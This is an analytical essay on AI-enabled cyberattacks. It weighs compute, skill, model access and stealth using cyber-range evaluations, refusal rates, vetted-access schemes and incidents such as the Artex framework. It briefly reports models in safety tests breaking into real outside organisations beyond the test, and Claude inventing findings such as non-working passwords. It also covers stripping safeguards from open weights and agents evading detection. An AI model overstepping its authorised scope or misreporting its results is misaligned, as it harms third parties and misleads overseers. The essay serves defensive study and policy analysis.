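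In the dispute with Breunig, Sanfilippo objected that a search for flaws, unlike a cryptocurrency puzzle, may have no solution. Zero Energy had no guaranteed route through it, but the two Astra models found one in all 23 completed runs. One network can't show how often this would happen elsewhere, but the result is stronger evidence than success on a range with a planted weakness.

AISI also saw the models form and test hypotheses and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. It calls this "original and experimental security research". The veteran researcher who spoke to Ptacek expected agents to produce only variations on documented themes. AISI's description counts against that expectation, though a model can do original research on one network and still find a familiar kind of weakness.

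### The gap between Sol and Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so the change from no successes to success in every run took only a few months. The difference is too large to be luck. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the range in all 12 of its runs, so its chance of success was probably at least 78% per attempt. For GPT-6 Astra, the chance was probably at least 76%. If Sol also had 12 attempts, its chance was probably no higher than 22%.

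A 22% chance would still be useful to an attacker who could start again after each failure, because 12 attempts would give a 95% chance of at least one success. AISI acknowledges that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, so Sol's failures support Sanfilippo only at the budget AISI gave it. AISI could check whether Sol was still making progress when its attempts ended. If Sol's runs stalled early, as Opus 4.6's did on ExploitGym, a larger budget probably wouldn't have helped.

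AISI could also repeat the test with a much larger budget. If each Sol run cost ten times as much as GPT-6 Astra's median success, 12 runs would cost about $51,000. One success would show that more tokens could make up for at least part of the gap between the models. Twelve more failures would make Sanfilippo's explanation more likely.

Both Astra models always succeeded, so an attacker with the older one could get the same result by paying about two and a half times as much and waiting longer. A better model can make an impossible attack possible, and a further improvement can make that attack cheaper. An attacker without the better model can make up for only the second kind of improvement by spending more.

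Prices have also fallen. Mythos Preview's successes on The Last Ones cost an estimated $1,400 each in April, far less than Breunig's price implied. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra could solve a harder network for $168. The invented group of four experts, spending $5,000 a month on tokens, could pay for about 30 such attacks instead of the three networks its people could get through. The last stage would then become the limit, since only four victims a month would pay. This calculation applies only if real networks are like Zero Energy and nobody removes the agent.

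### Networks without defenders

The main limitation of Zero Energy is that no security team was watching. It had automatic controls that could block some actions, but nobody investigated suspicious behaviour or removed the intruder. The earlier ranges were easier still because they had neither active defenders nor the usual defensive tools, and agents were not penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

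This makes a range more like offline exploit development than a live attack. An agent in an unwatched network can make many mistakes and keep whatever works. Heelan's argument would predict steady gains in such a network, like those on The Last Ones, but these results don't show that the same gains would appear in a network with defenders.

Several other conditions differed from a real attack. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. A configuration mistake also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but AISI says they effectively started as an attacker who already had a foothold. The earlier ranges also began with access to the network, so none of the three ranges tests how well an agent can break in from outside.

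Zero Energy was also smaller than most company networks, so it took less time to explore. Other differences made the task harder, since the network had no real users to deceive and no cloud systems to provide more possible entrances. The models also had no internet access. AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling" because the models may be able to do more than this range required. That is a reasonable description of their technical ability, but their success rate could still be much lower against an active security team.

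Speed may partly make up for poor stealth if the defender is slow. If a company always removed an intruder exactly 24 hours after the attack started, at least six of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs would have finished in time, compared with at most five of the older GPT-6 Astra's 11. If the company removed the intruder after five hours, every run would have failed.

Evidence about stealth is less impressive. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes that in March 2026 the NCSC thought models' attacks were noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open cyber ranges from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, produced similar results in June. Agents exploited real web vulnerabilities, moved through networks like those of companies and sometimes got past the defences on individual machines. But they left warning signs under pressure from defenders, struggled with long sequences of work after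 breaking in, and had results that varied a lot from run to run.

Newer models have improved at that long work, but perhaps not at hiding. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol several groups of short tasks.

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
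| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

AISI found these same two models very different on Zero Energy, but whatever allowed GPT-6 Astra to solve that network did not noticeably raise its evasion score. If an intrusion required five independent successes at evasion, a 52% chance at each would give it about a 4% chance overall. In DeepMind's early-2025 trial, by contrast, Gemini 2.0 Flash did better at staying hidden than at exploiting vulnerabilities. The two sets of tasks are too different to show that the pattern has reversed, but progress in exploitation doesn't guarantee progress in stealth.

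Irregular also found no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra against fully hardened targets, although the same model beat AISI's hardened network. "Hardened" describes a wide range of defences, and the two organisations used different targets. The Zero Energy result therefore doesn't show that the model can get into any well-protected company.

Removing an intruder does not always return a network to its original state. Sperisen and colleagues saw one model use another model's earlier progress, which saved time and money. They warn that the same could happen after an incomplete repair or clean-up. A failed attempt might then make the next one easier, so calculations that treat attempts as independent could underestimate the attacker's chances.

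### Agents inside real organisations

According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic and Irregular reviewed earlier capture-the-flag exercises and found three incidents, the first in April, in which Anthropic's models had compromised real organisations outside the test. Testers had given the models a fictional scenario and told them to retrieve a flag from another machine on the network. The models got into the outside organisations using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

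Two of the three organisations said they hadn't detected the activity before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. An organisation with weak passwords may also have weak monitoring, so this shows that a noisy attack can succeed when nobody is monitoring for it, not that the models were good at hiding. The cases are useful because they came from a review of the attacker's activity, whereas victims' records can include only the intrusions they notice.

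陈 reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thinks it possible, even likely, that the newest models could break into some UK organisations, given the security the NCSC usually sees. He is talking about ordinary organisations, many of which are less well protected than Zero Energy, so he could be right even if the models can't hide from a good security team.

### A range that could test stealth

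AISI plans to fix some of Zero Energy's weaknesses. The next version will have separate tests for an attacker outside the network and one already inside it. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with active monitoring, real-time incident response, and software that watches individual machines for suspicious activity. In early 2025, Ghanem had listed defensive tools among the aims of AISI's range design.

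Adding defenders would show whether agents can beat them, but to learn whether stealth remains a human skill, AISI would have to compare agents with people. It could test three kinds of attacker against the same network and type of security team: agents alone, human experts alone, and experts working with agents. The defenders shouldn't know which kind they face or when an attack will begin. The test should also include simulated employees doing normal work and some periods with no attack. Otherwise the defenders could treat every unusual event as hostile, which would be impractical at a real company.

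The main result would be the share of attacks that reach their goal before the defenders remove the intruder. AISI should also record when the first alarm sounds and how long the defenders take to respond, to distinguish stealthy attackers from fast ones. An attacker might work for two weeks without triggering an alarm, or it might trigger one after ten minutes and still finish in an hour because the defenders were slow to respond.

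AISI could test whether computation improves stealth by repeating the agents' runs with different token budgets but the same limit on actions in the network. Agents could then use extra tokens only to choose their actions more carefully. If they stayed hidden longer with larger budgets, stealth would be at least partly limited by computation. If larger budgets made no difference but a newer model did better, Sanfilippo's view would apply to stealth too. Stealth would still depend on human skill if experts consistently stayed hidden longer than every agent, or if an expert's help improved an agent's stealth much more than extra tokens did.

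In some runs, AISI could also tell the agents whenever they set off an alarm. Real intruders often don't know when they have, so they can't learn from the mistake. If the agents hid well only with this information, the problem would be the lack of a verifier, but if they still kept making the same mistakes, it would be the model itself.

Such a test would need far more people than Zero Energy did. Reliably telling a 50% success rate from an 80% one takes about 40 runs for each kind of attacker. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, the computation for 40 runs would come to less than $7,000. But at its median time, the security team would need to keep watch for more than 600 hours, and the human attackers would need many more hours. AISI could save money by using automated defenders, but the test would then measure how well agents hide from software, which may be easier or harder than hiding from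 an experienced analyst.

Even a good range might not reproduce the distractions and shortcuts of a working organisation. Attacking a copy of a real system can be a more realistic test. AISI did this with its own research platform, in a separate test environment with no real data. The agent started with a researcher's level of access and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. AISI says the findings applied equally to the live platform. A company could do the same with a copy of its network and have its usual security team defend it during ordinary shifts. If agents regularly reached their goal unnoticed, it would be hard to argue that stealth still required a human expert.

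## Which attackers can get the models and pay for the tokens

AISI ran the Zero Energy test without the models' cyber safeguards and, as Constantin notes, on a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. Almost no attacker has such access. An attacker who wants the same results first needs the same model or an equally good one.

The two-way test compares adding people with adding computation, using the same model throughout. A third comparison gives the attacker a better model without adding either. If that raises output more than doubling the people or the computation would, access to models is the limit. Attackers can download an open-weight model or use a closed one that its developer controls.

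### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of open-weight and closed models on hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Some tasks suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, while the eight hardest would normally need someone with at least ten years' experience. AISI matched open-weight models with closed models that had about the same success rate and counted the months between their releases.

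GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched Opus 4.5, which came out five months before it. Open models released between January and September 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models when AISI allowed 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks. Newer models gain more from long attempts, so the low token limit alone could have hidden a wider gap.

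The gap was wider on The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step corporate range. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimates an overall lag of four to seven months. That seems too low for DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that AISI doesn't count as a frontier model for hacking.

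AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because the next step was too hard or because the model lost track of a long plan. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspects that open models look stronger than they are and generalise less well. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which sells closed models.

Within weeks, in July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a stronger open model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint study by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The paper's 12 August update reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the range in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed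 models did so in six and seven. Its average was one step above that of Opus 4.6, which was five months older, so the lag on this range was still within AISI's estimate.

Kimi K3 did much worse at building exploits. On ExploitBench, the test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24% but didn't produce a single full exploit. The most capable closed models produced 20 on average, and Mythos Preview had already produced 18 in results published in May. The best models are improving so fast that a model a few months behind can fail to build any full exploits while they build them regularly. A lag in months is therefore a poor measure of the difference in ability.

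Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* shows the same split. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a task in Irregular's set of multi-stage attack scenarios, on which every publicly evaluated model had scored zero at the end of 2025. It solved no tasks in a harder set, which required open-ended searches for flaws in real targets. Irregular thinks open models are limited mainly by poor reliability over long operations, more than by gaps in basic security knowledge.

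More recent figures don't show the gap closing. In October, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the top open model on its index of hacking ability. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this figure doesn't prove that the gap has widened since July.

All these figures compare release dates, so they understate how far behind an attacker usually is. As an invented example, suppose a new leading open model comes out every three months and is five months behind on the day of its release. An attacker who relies on open models would be eight months behind just before the next release.

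### Cheap runs and cheap successes

Open models cost less to run than closed ones, in one case far less. AISI compared GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with Opus 4.5, using the developers' advertised prices. The last column covers only tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Model | Range run of 100 million tokens | Average task that both models always solved |
|---|---|---|
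| Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |

AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed. On tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro could do, it was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5, so an attacker would have little reason to pay more.

On harder tasks, the model that is cheapest per run may not be cheapest per success. A model that costs a hundredth as much per run as another saves money only if it succeeds more than a hundredth as often.

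AISI reported no completed run of The Last Ones by either open model. Mythos Preview's successes there cost an estimated $1,400 each. At $1.19 per run, DeepSeek V4-Pro would have to complete at least one run in about 1,200 to cost less per success. Ten failures can't rule this out, because they show only that its success rate is probably below 26%. AISI could test this with about 3,600 runs, which would cost around $4,300. If all of them failed, a success rate of one in 1,200 would be unlikely.

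Closed models are also getting cheaper. GPT-6.2 Astra solved the harder Zero Energy network at a median cost of $168. DeepSeek V4-Pro would need to solve it about once in 140 runs to match that cost.

A failed attempt in a live network costs the attacker more than the tokens it used. If each failure also costs $500 in lost access and equipment (an invented figure), the savings from a cheaper model hardly matter, and the more reliable model is almost certainly the better buy. A careful attacker might use a cheap model for offline work it can do reliably and an expensive one for steps where failure is costly.

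### Refusals, monitoring and vetted access

The developer of a closed model can control who uses it and monitor what they do. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI trains its model to refuse harmful requests, runs automatic classifiers to detect misuse, and searches past activity for attackers whom the other protections missed. It also applies stricter refusals to accounts that look risky and gives only approved users the most advanced hacking abilities.

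These protections have mattered more since September, when OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" rating for cybersecurity. A model earns the rating if it can either find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's decision to give GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol the same rating in November. OpenAI rates its own models, but Constantin reports that AISI's results support the rating for both Astra models.

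The public version of GPT-6 Astra reviews and repairs code but refuses to write even a demonstration exploit, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). The full version went first to a small group of testers, including the US government.

Other approved users apply through a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work, and Red gives access to specialised models for authorised attacks and vulnerability research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced hacking requests that its models completed in an internal test.

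| Model and type of access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from GPT-5.6 Sol, so most of the difference between 1.5% and 95% comes from what OpenAI trained each model to refuse. Someone with an ordinary account can't close that gap by buying more tokens. Daybreak Blue removes the outer screening but barely changes the result, which suggests the model's own training blocks most of these requests.

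Refusals work less well against people who try to get around them. In a test made up of such attempts, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's admission that the next models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, had become less resistant in some respects. OpenAI then adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse.

We can't infer from a refusal rate what share of attacks would fail. Attackers benefit from being able to ask again after a refusal. But a long intrusion needs many answers, and each request gives the developer another chance to notice a pattern and close the account. Bans also come only after some use. For example, Anthropic's 832 banned accounts had all used its models for malicious activity before they were banned.

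Vetting keeps out people who can't prove who they are and what they need the model for. OpenAI verifies the identity of Daybreak users, restricts what they may do and monitors them. Since September it has also required individual users to sign in with a hardware security key, which makes a stolen password much less useful. When security companies use OpenAI's restricted models on a customer's behalf, the customer doesn't get access to the models, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*.

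Each approved organisation is another place where access can leak. If each of 150 organisations had a 1% chance of leaking access in a year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one leak would be 78%. The blog post on GPT-6 Astra reports that members of an online group reached Anthropic's restricted model this year without permission. A leaked account is less valuable than a stolen copy of the model, because the developer can close the account once it notices the leak.

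None of these protections applies to an open-weight model that an attacker runs privately. AISI says people can often remove a model's trained refusals once they have its weights. AISI had little need to do this in its July tests, because DeepSeek V4-Pro refused only occasionally and usually complied when asked again. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in tests by AISI and CAISI.

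### Why computation can still run short

A free model still needs expensive hardware. Irregular says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time. This reduces the computation per token, but all the parameters normally have to be in fast memory. Even when heavily compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,400 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so just storing the model takes 18 of them.

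At $3 per chip per hour (an invented price), 18 chips would cost about $1,300 a day, or $39,000 a month. A criminal gang could pay that. The same machines can also run many agents at once, which lowers the cost of each attempt. A novice running a few attempts would do better to pay a hosting company by the token. But the company can monitor and ban its customers, so the novice loses much of the privacy that makes an open model attractive.

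Providers also limit how fast customers can use tokens, and a new account that suddenly runs hundreds of agents is easy to notice. As a hypothetical example, if a provider bans each account after 20 attempts, an attacker who needs 1,000 attempts needs 50 accounts. Creating those accounts takes labour and false identities, so the attacker can run short of usable computation while still having plenty of money.

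Some attackers avoid paying by hijacking someone else's account or servers. Stolen computation costs them almost nothing per token, but they lose access when the owner notices the charges. Buying resold access may be easier, though the buyer has to trust a criminal to provide the promised model and not keep copies of the work. Neither method provides steady access for a search that lasts months.

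In November, Epoch AI estimated from chip sales and performance data that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity measured in the usual way had grown 2.6-fold. At 4.6-fold a year, capacity doubles about every five and a half months.

Attackers compete with everyone else who runs agents, so they may not be able to afford 4.6 times as many attempts. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. If demand grows faster than capacity, providers can raise prices or ration access. But Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that much of the world's AI computation happens outside the top laboratories, and an attacker with an open model can rent some of that computing power.

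Attackers also need very little computing power by the industry's standards. Ten thousand range runs at $85 each would cost $850,000. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computation and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $850,000 every 11 minutes. In a worldwide shortage, most attackers would face higher prices and stricter limits long before the chips ran out.

The price of a given level of AI ability has been falling faster than capacity has grown. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance on general tests, which don't measure hacking, has fallen by a factor of nine to 900 per year, depending on the level. If even the slowest of these declines applied to attacks, a successful attack that costs $1,400 today would cost about $160 in a year. Token prices would soon stop being a constraint for an attacker who only wants to keep breaking into the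 same kind of network.

### States, criminal groups and lone novices

States with unrestricted access to a frontier model come closest to compute-limited offence, at least in finding flaws and building exploits. They can pay experts, prepare good automatic checks and search offline for months. Anthropic's search of OpenBSD cost just under $20,000, so a similar search of 10,000 programs would cost up to $200 million. A state might want to repeat that search with every better model, and a larger budget would let it search more software. Once a state's agents are inside a foreign ministry's network, staying hidden probably matters more than the number of tokens.

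Few states have a leading AI company that might give them such access. The others can use open models, trick their way past vetting or try to steal a model's weights. Until they get a model that can build full exploits against well-defended software, access limits what they can do with AI alone. Their human experts still matter a lot, and a state with enough experts may not need the best model.

What limits a criminal group depends on its target. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts on The Last Ones, which suggests that open models can already take over some small, weakly defended networks from an initial foothold. Gangs that attack such networks need neither vetted access to restricted models nor much money for tokens, so collecting payment, or finding people to do it, is more likely to limit them. A gang that wants to break into hardened companies is limited by access, because spending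 more on an open model may never achieve what a restricted model can do in one attempt.

Lone novices can also afford the tokens, since Sperisen and colleagues' CTF runs were cheap. But novices are the least likely attackers to pass vetting, keep many accounts active or set up a large model on rented servers. Limited access holds them back most on difficult targets. On easy ones, they still need to know what to do with a network after an agent has broken into it. If a stronger open model were released and hosting companies offered it with few checks, much of the access problem would disappear within days.

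## What attackers have been seen to do

Cheap open models can already take over some weakly defended networks in tests. Evidence that attackers use them this way comes from three groups that each see only part of what happens: AI companies that monitor their own customers, security firms that investigate break-ins, and governments.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The first detailed case came from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using its coding agent Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic banned the accounts, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025).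 A summary by the law firm Paul Weiss, *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, puts Claude's share of the operation at 80 to 90%.

Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by listing passwords that didn't work. The operators therefore had to check its results. Heelan expects this bottleneck wherever an agent lacks a good verifier.

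If a model takes over a share *a* of the working hours, the same group can run 1/(1 − *a*) times as many operations. At 80 to 90%, that is five to ten times as many. The group would still be skill-limited, because each new operation would take some of an operator's time. The gain would be smaller if the 80 to 90% refers to steps instead of hours and people kept the slowest steps.

Outside researchers reasonably doubted the figure when it came out. Anthropic was the only witness to most of the activity, it sells the model involved, and it didn't name the victims, so nobody could compare its account with theirs. "Some of about 30" is also too vague to give a success rate.

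### A quiet summer and a busy autumn

The February edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described more modest uses. It found that in late 2025 attackers were using AI mainly to study targets, deceive people and write malware faster. By September, Google was warning that criminals and states were increasingly using AI to automate and scale up their attacks, according to Townsend's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026). That month, The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) described a criminal who used a team of agents to steal thousands of login credentials in less than six hours.

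The overall number of attacks hadn't obviously changed. On 22 September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, for the news site The Record, that software makers had been patching at record rates since June but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts still had not seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found.

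Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that people using "agentic offensive frameworks" had hit organisations in several sectors. This software connects a language model to hacking tools and coordinates its agents. Many of the frameworks were built for authorised security testing. The NCSC says attacks are getting cheaper largely because attackers combine these frameworks with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

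These reports don't necessarily conflict. If the same attackers are switching from older methods, AI-assisted attacks can multiply while the total barely changes. The November statement also covers several weeks after the September one. But it gives no numbers, so outsiders can't tell whether "marked" means a rise of a third or a tenfold increase.

In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) write that the security company Wiz had linked nine publicly disclosed incidents by the end of October, and that companies disclosed another 20 in the following three weeks. Requests for help from Wiz's incident response team tripled. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and victims may have become more willing to report them once the subject was in the news. Even so, requests for emergency help are better evidence than a count of suspicious traffic, because organisations usually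 ask for such help only when they think something has gone wrong.

### Artex

Most of the named cases involve Artex, an open-source framework that a Chinese security engineer published in the summer of 2026. He denied responsibility for its misuse and removed it in October, but copies and a commercial version still circulate. McCarthy and Ramati stress that many unrelated people use Artex, so knowing that it was used in an attack is not enough to identify the attacker.

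The FBI said in a 13 November alert about Artex that some intrusions had gone from the choice of a target to privileged access in under three hours, and that people with "minimal technical expertise" could use the tool to attack many organisations at once. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) adds that researchers had found more than 1,600 Artex control panels exposed to the internet. That count may include panels that were never used in an attack, and it leaves out installations behind firewalls.

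The alert reprinted in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) gives figures for two campaigns. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information about roughly 67,000 people. In the other campaign, against customers of the software company ConnectWise, attackers tried to sign in at more than 2,250 organisations, but they could have entered far fewer. Microsoft attributes the ConnectWise attack to a group backed by the Chinese state.

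The best-known victim is the European Commission, which detected an attack on 22 October and, according to Xinhua's *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack in October* (2026), confirmed it internally four days later. The attack reportedly disrupted personnel systems, including payroll and medical reimbursements, for more than ten days. The Commission says the attackers used a publicly available AI tool but won't name it. According to Martin's *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool* (2026), POLITICO reported that the EU's own cybersecurity service had identified the tool as Artex. This was the first time the EU had reported an AI-assisted attack on itself, according to Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Cyberattack Targeted EU in October, Official Confirms* (2026).

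It is unclear how much the attackers achieved. Investigators had found no evidence of a breach affecting Commission staff as a whole, and the spokesman knew of no ransom demand. The Commission also took several applications offline as a precaution, so at least some of the disruption came from the response. An attack can therefore do damage even if the attackers don't get what they wanted.

### More skill or more attempts?

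According to Martin's account of the NCSC's description, these attacks used no new weaknesses, and the agents' tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents' activity was noisy and easy to detect, but they worked faster than people without such tools, searched more thoroughly, learned from failures at once and cost little to run in large numbers.

One interpretation is that computing power is replacing skill. An intrusion still requires recognising a weakness, deciding what to try next and combining several small gains, but the FBI thinks software can now do this for people who couldn't do it themselves. The NCSC's remark about typical attackers is compatible with that, because a tool that offers nothing new to an experienced criminal can still help a beginner a great deal. But neither agency has published evidence about who the operators are, and the state-backed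 group in the ConnectWise case presumably had skilled people already.

On the other reading, computing power is multiplying attacks that were always simple. Todd, in *FBI ARTEX Alert*, points out that these intruders often get in through access that an organisation has already granted, which he calls logging in instead of breaking in. The agents that reached real systems during AI companies' own safety tests this year also mostly used basic methods. Even before AI, none of this needed an elite researcher, but somebody had to check a very large number of organisations, which was too tedious to be worth doing by hand.

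Noise and a low success rate may not matter to such an attacker. Suppose each attempt costs $1.19, the price of one of AISI's long range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and one organisation in a hundred (an invented rate) has a weakness the agent can use. Trying 10,000 organisations then costs $11,900 and produces 100 footholds at $119 each. A person who spent an hour on each organisation would need 10,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

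In that example, computing power replaces labour more than expertise, so the second reading fits most of the autumn's evidence better, although the first is probably true of some beginners. The two-way test would give a clear result for this type of attack, because doubling the tokens would roughly double the footholds until the attacker ran out of new targets. Computing power can become the limit on the number of attacks while their quality still depends on experts or better models.

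The attackers' choice of model also suggests that model quality wasn't what mattered most against these targets. Greig quotes the FBI's finding that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated on the Artex systems that investigators had analysed, because they were inexpensive and capable enough, and had few noticeable safeguards. If quality had mattered most, more attackers would presumably have paid for better models or tried harder to get them. Attacks that use forgotten passwords don't contradict Sanfilippo's argument, which was about subtle flaws in software that has already been searched thoroughly.

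Some attackers seem to want more computation than they are willing to pay for. Amazon found groups using Artex to steal credentials for AI services, then using the stolen accounts to run the agents that searched for more credentials. If finding one account uses $50 of tokens and each stolen account provides $200 of tokens before its owner notices (both figures invented), every theft can fund four more. The attacker is then limited by the number of unprotected accounts and how quickly owners close them, rather than by budget. Thieves may also take accounts to sell them, so this doesn't prove that they were short of computation.

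The FBI says that Artex sets off alarms but works too fast for many security teams to respond in time. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, explains in Martin's September article that defenders can't simply automate their response, because defensive work often lacks the clear signal that an attacker's agent gets when an exploit works. A wrong move can also shut down the system they are trying to protect.

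Less is known about what happens after the agents get in. According to Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, the NCSC said that some attacks caused downtime and others left a foothold for agents or people to use later. If a person has to turn each foothold into money, a small gang may not be able to use a hundred of them. The published cases mostly cover access and stolen data, not profits, so they don't yet show whether the later stages hold attackers back as Hughes and his colleagues expect.

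### A steady share of a larger total

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) cites VulnCheck's count of more than 100,000 vulnerabilities recorded by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

A constant share of a doubled total is a doubled number. The table uses round figures and applies the 1.4% to both years.

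| | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities recorded | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Exploited, at 1.4% | 700 | 1,400 |
| Exploited per day | 1.9 | 4.4 |

The share would have had to fall to 0.7% for the number of exploited flaws to stay at 700. If a fixed group of experts had been writing all the exploits, the share should have fallen roughly that far as the number of flaws grew, because the experts could have chosen different flaws but not handled twice as many. The steady share therefore suggests that the supply of exploits grew along with the number of flaws. Exploits may have become easier to write, but there may also have been more easily exploited flaws, or the firms that record exploitation may have monitored it more thoroughly.

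The share for 2026 will probably rise somewhat, because attackers have had most of a year to use a flaw disclosed in January but only days to use one disclosed in November.

These figures count flaws, not attacks, so a flaw used once against one company counts the same as one used against ten thousand. That may be why officials saw no matching rise in exploitation at the start of November while the number of exploited flaws was doubling. The count also leaves out most of what Artex operators seem to do, because a stolen password or an account with too many permissions normally has no entry in a catalogue of software flaws. Intrusions by those routes could increase tenfold without changing the 1.4% figure.

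### Time to exploitation and AI-built zero-days

The FBI's three hours start when an attacker picks a target, whereas time to exploitation starts when a flaw becomes public. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, Mythos Preview built its first Firefox exploit from a patch in under an hour. This shows how fast an AI model can build an exploit, but it doesn't measure how soon attackers usually strike.

Attackers have begun to automate this work. Google found one framework that wrote and launched exploits for already patched flaws without human input (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). In Google's view, the attackers' tools succeeded on their own but gave up stealth for speed and left plenty of traces (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). This is more automation than in the 2025 espionage campaign, in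 which people still did a tenth or more of the work. The tools' success despite poor stealth also fits Irregular's tests, in which a newer model had improved at exploitation but hardly at all at evasion.

Average times to exploitation can mislead because attackers exploit zero-days before disclosure, which counts as a negative time. If attackers exploit four n-days ten days after disclosure and one zero-day 60 days before it, the average is minus four days, even if they exploited the n-days no faster than before. Forecasters who want to know whether AI is speeding up the step from patch to exploit should therefore track only n-days.

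Many attackers don't yet need to be fast. Martin cites the NCSC's annual review, which found that even state-linked groups often used flaws that victims had left open even though a patch was available.

The closest case to an AI-built zero-day in a real attack dates from May 2026, when Google said it had identified, for the first time, a criminal with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped develop. The criminal planned to use it against many victims, but Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that. If Google is right about the exploit's origin, the case shows that a criminal had an AI-assisted zero-day, but not that it harmed anyone. It is also only one exploit, and Heelan's forecast of industrial production would need many, from attackers who previously couldn't make them.

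### What the records miss

Noisy attacks are the easiest to detect, so the cases that investigators study will make AI attacks look noisier than they are. Suppose agents carry out 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders detect 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. Investigators would see 90 noisy cases and 10 quiet ones, and might conclude that only a tenth of agents can hide when half of them can. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may put more weight on stealth.

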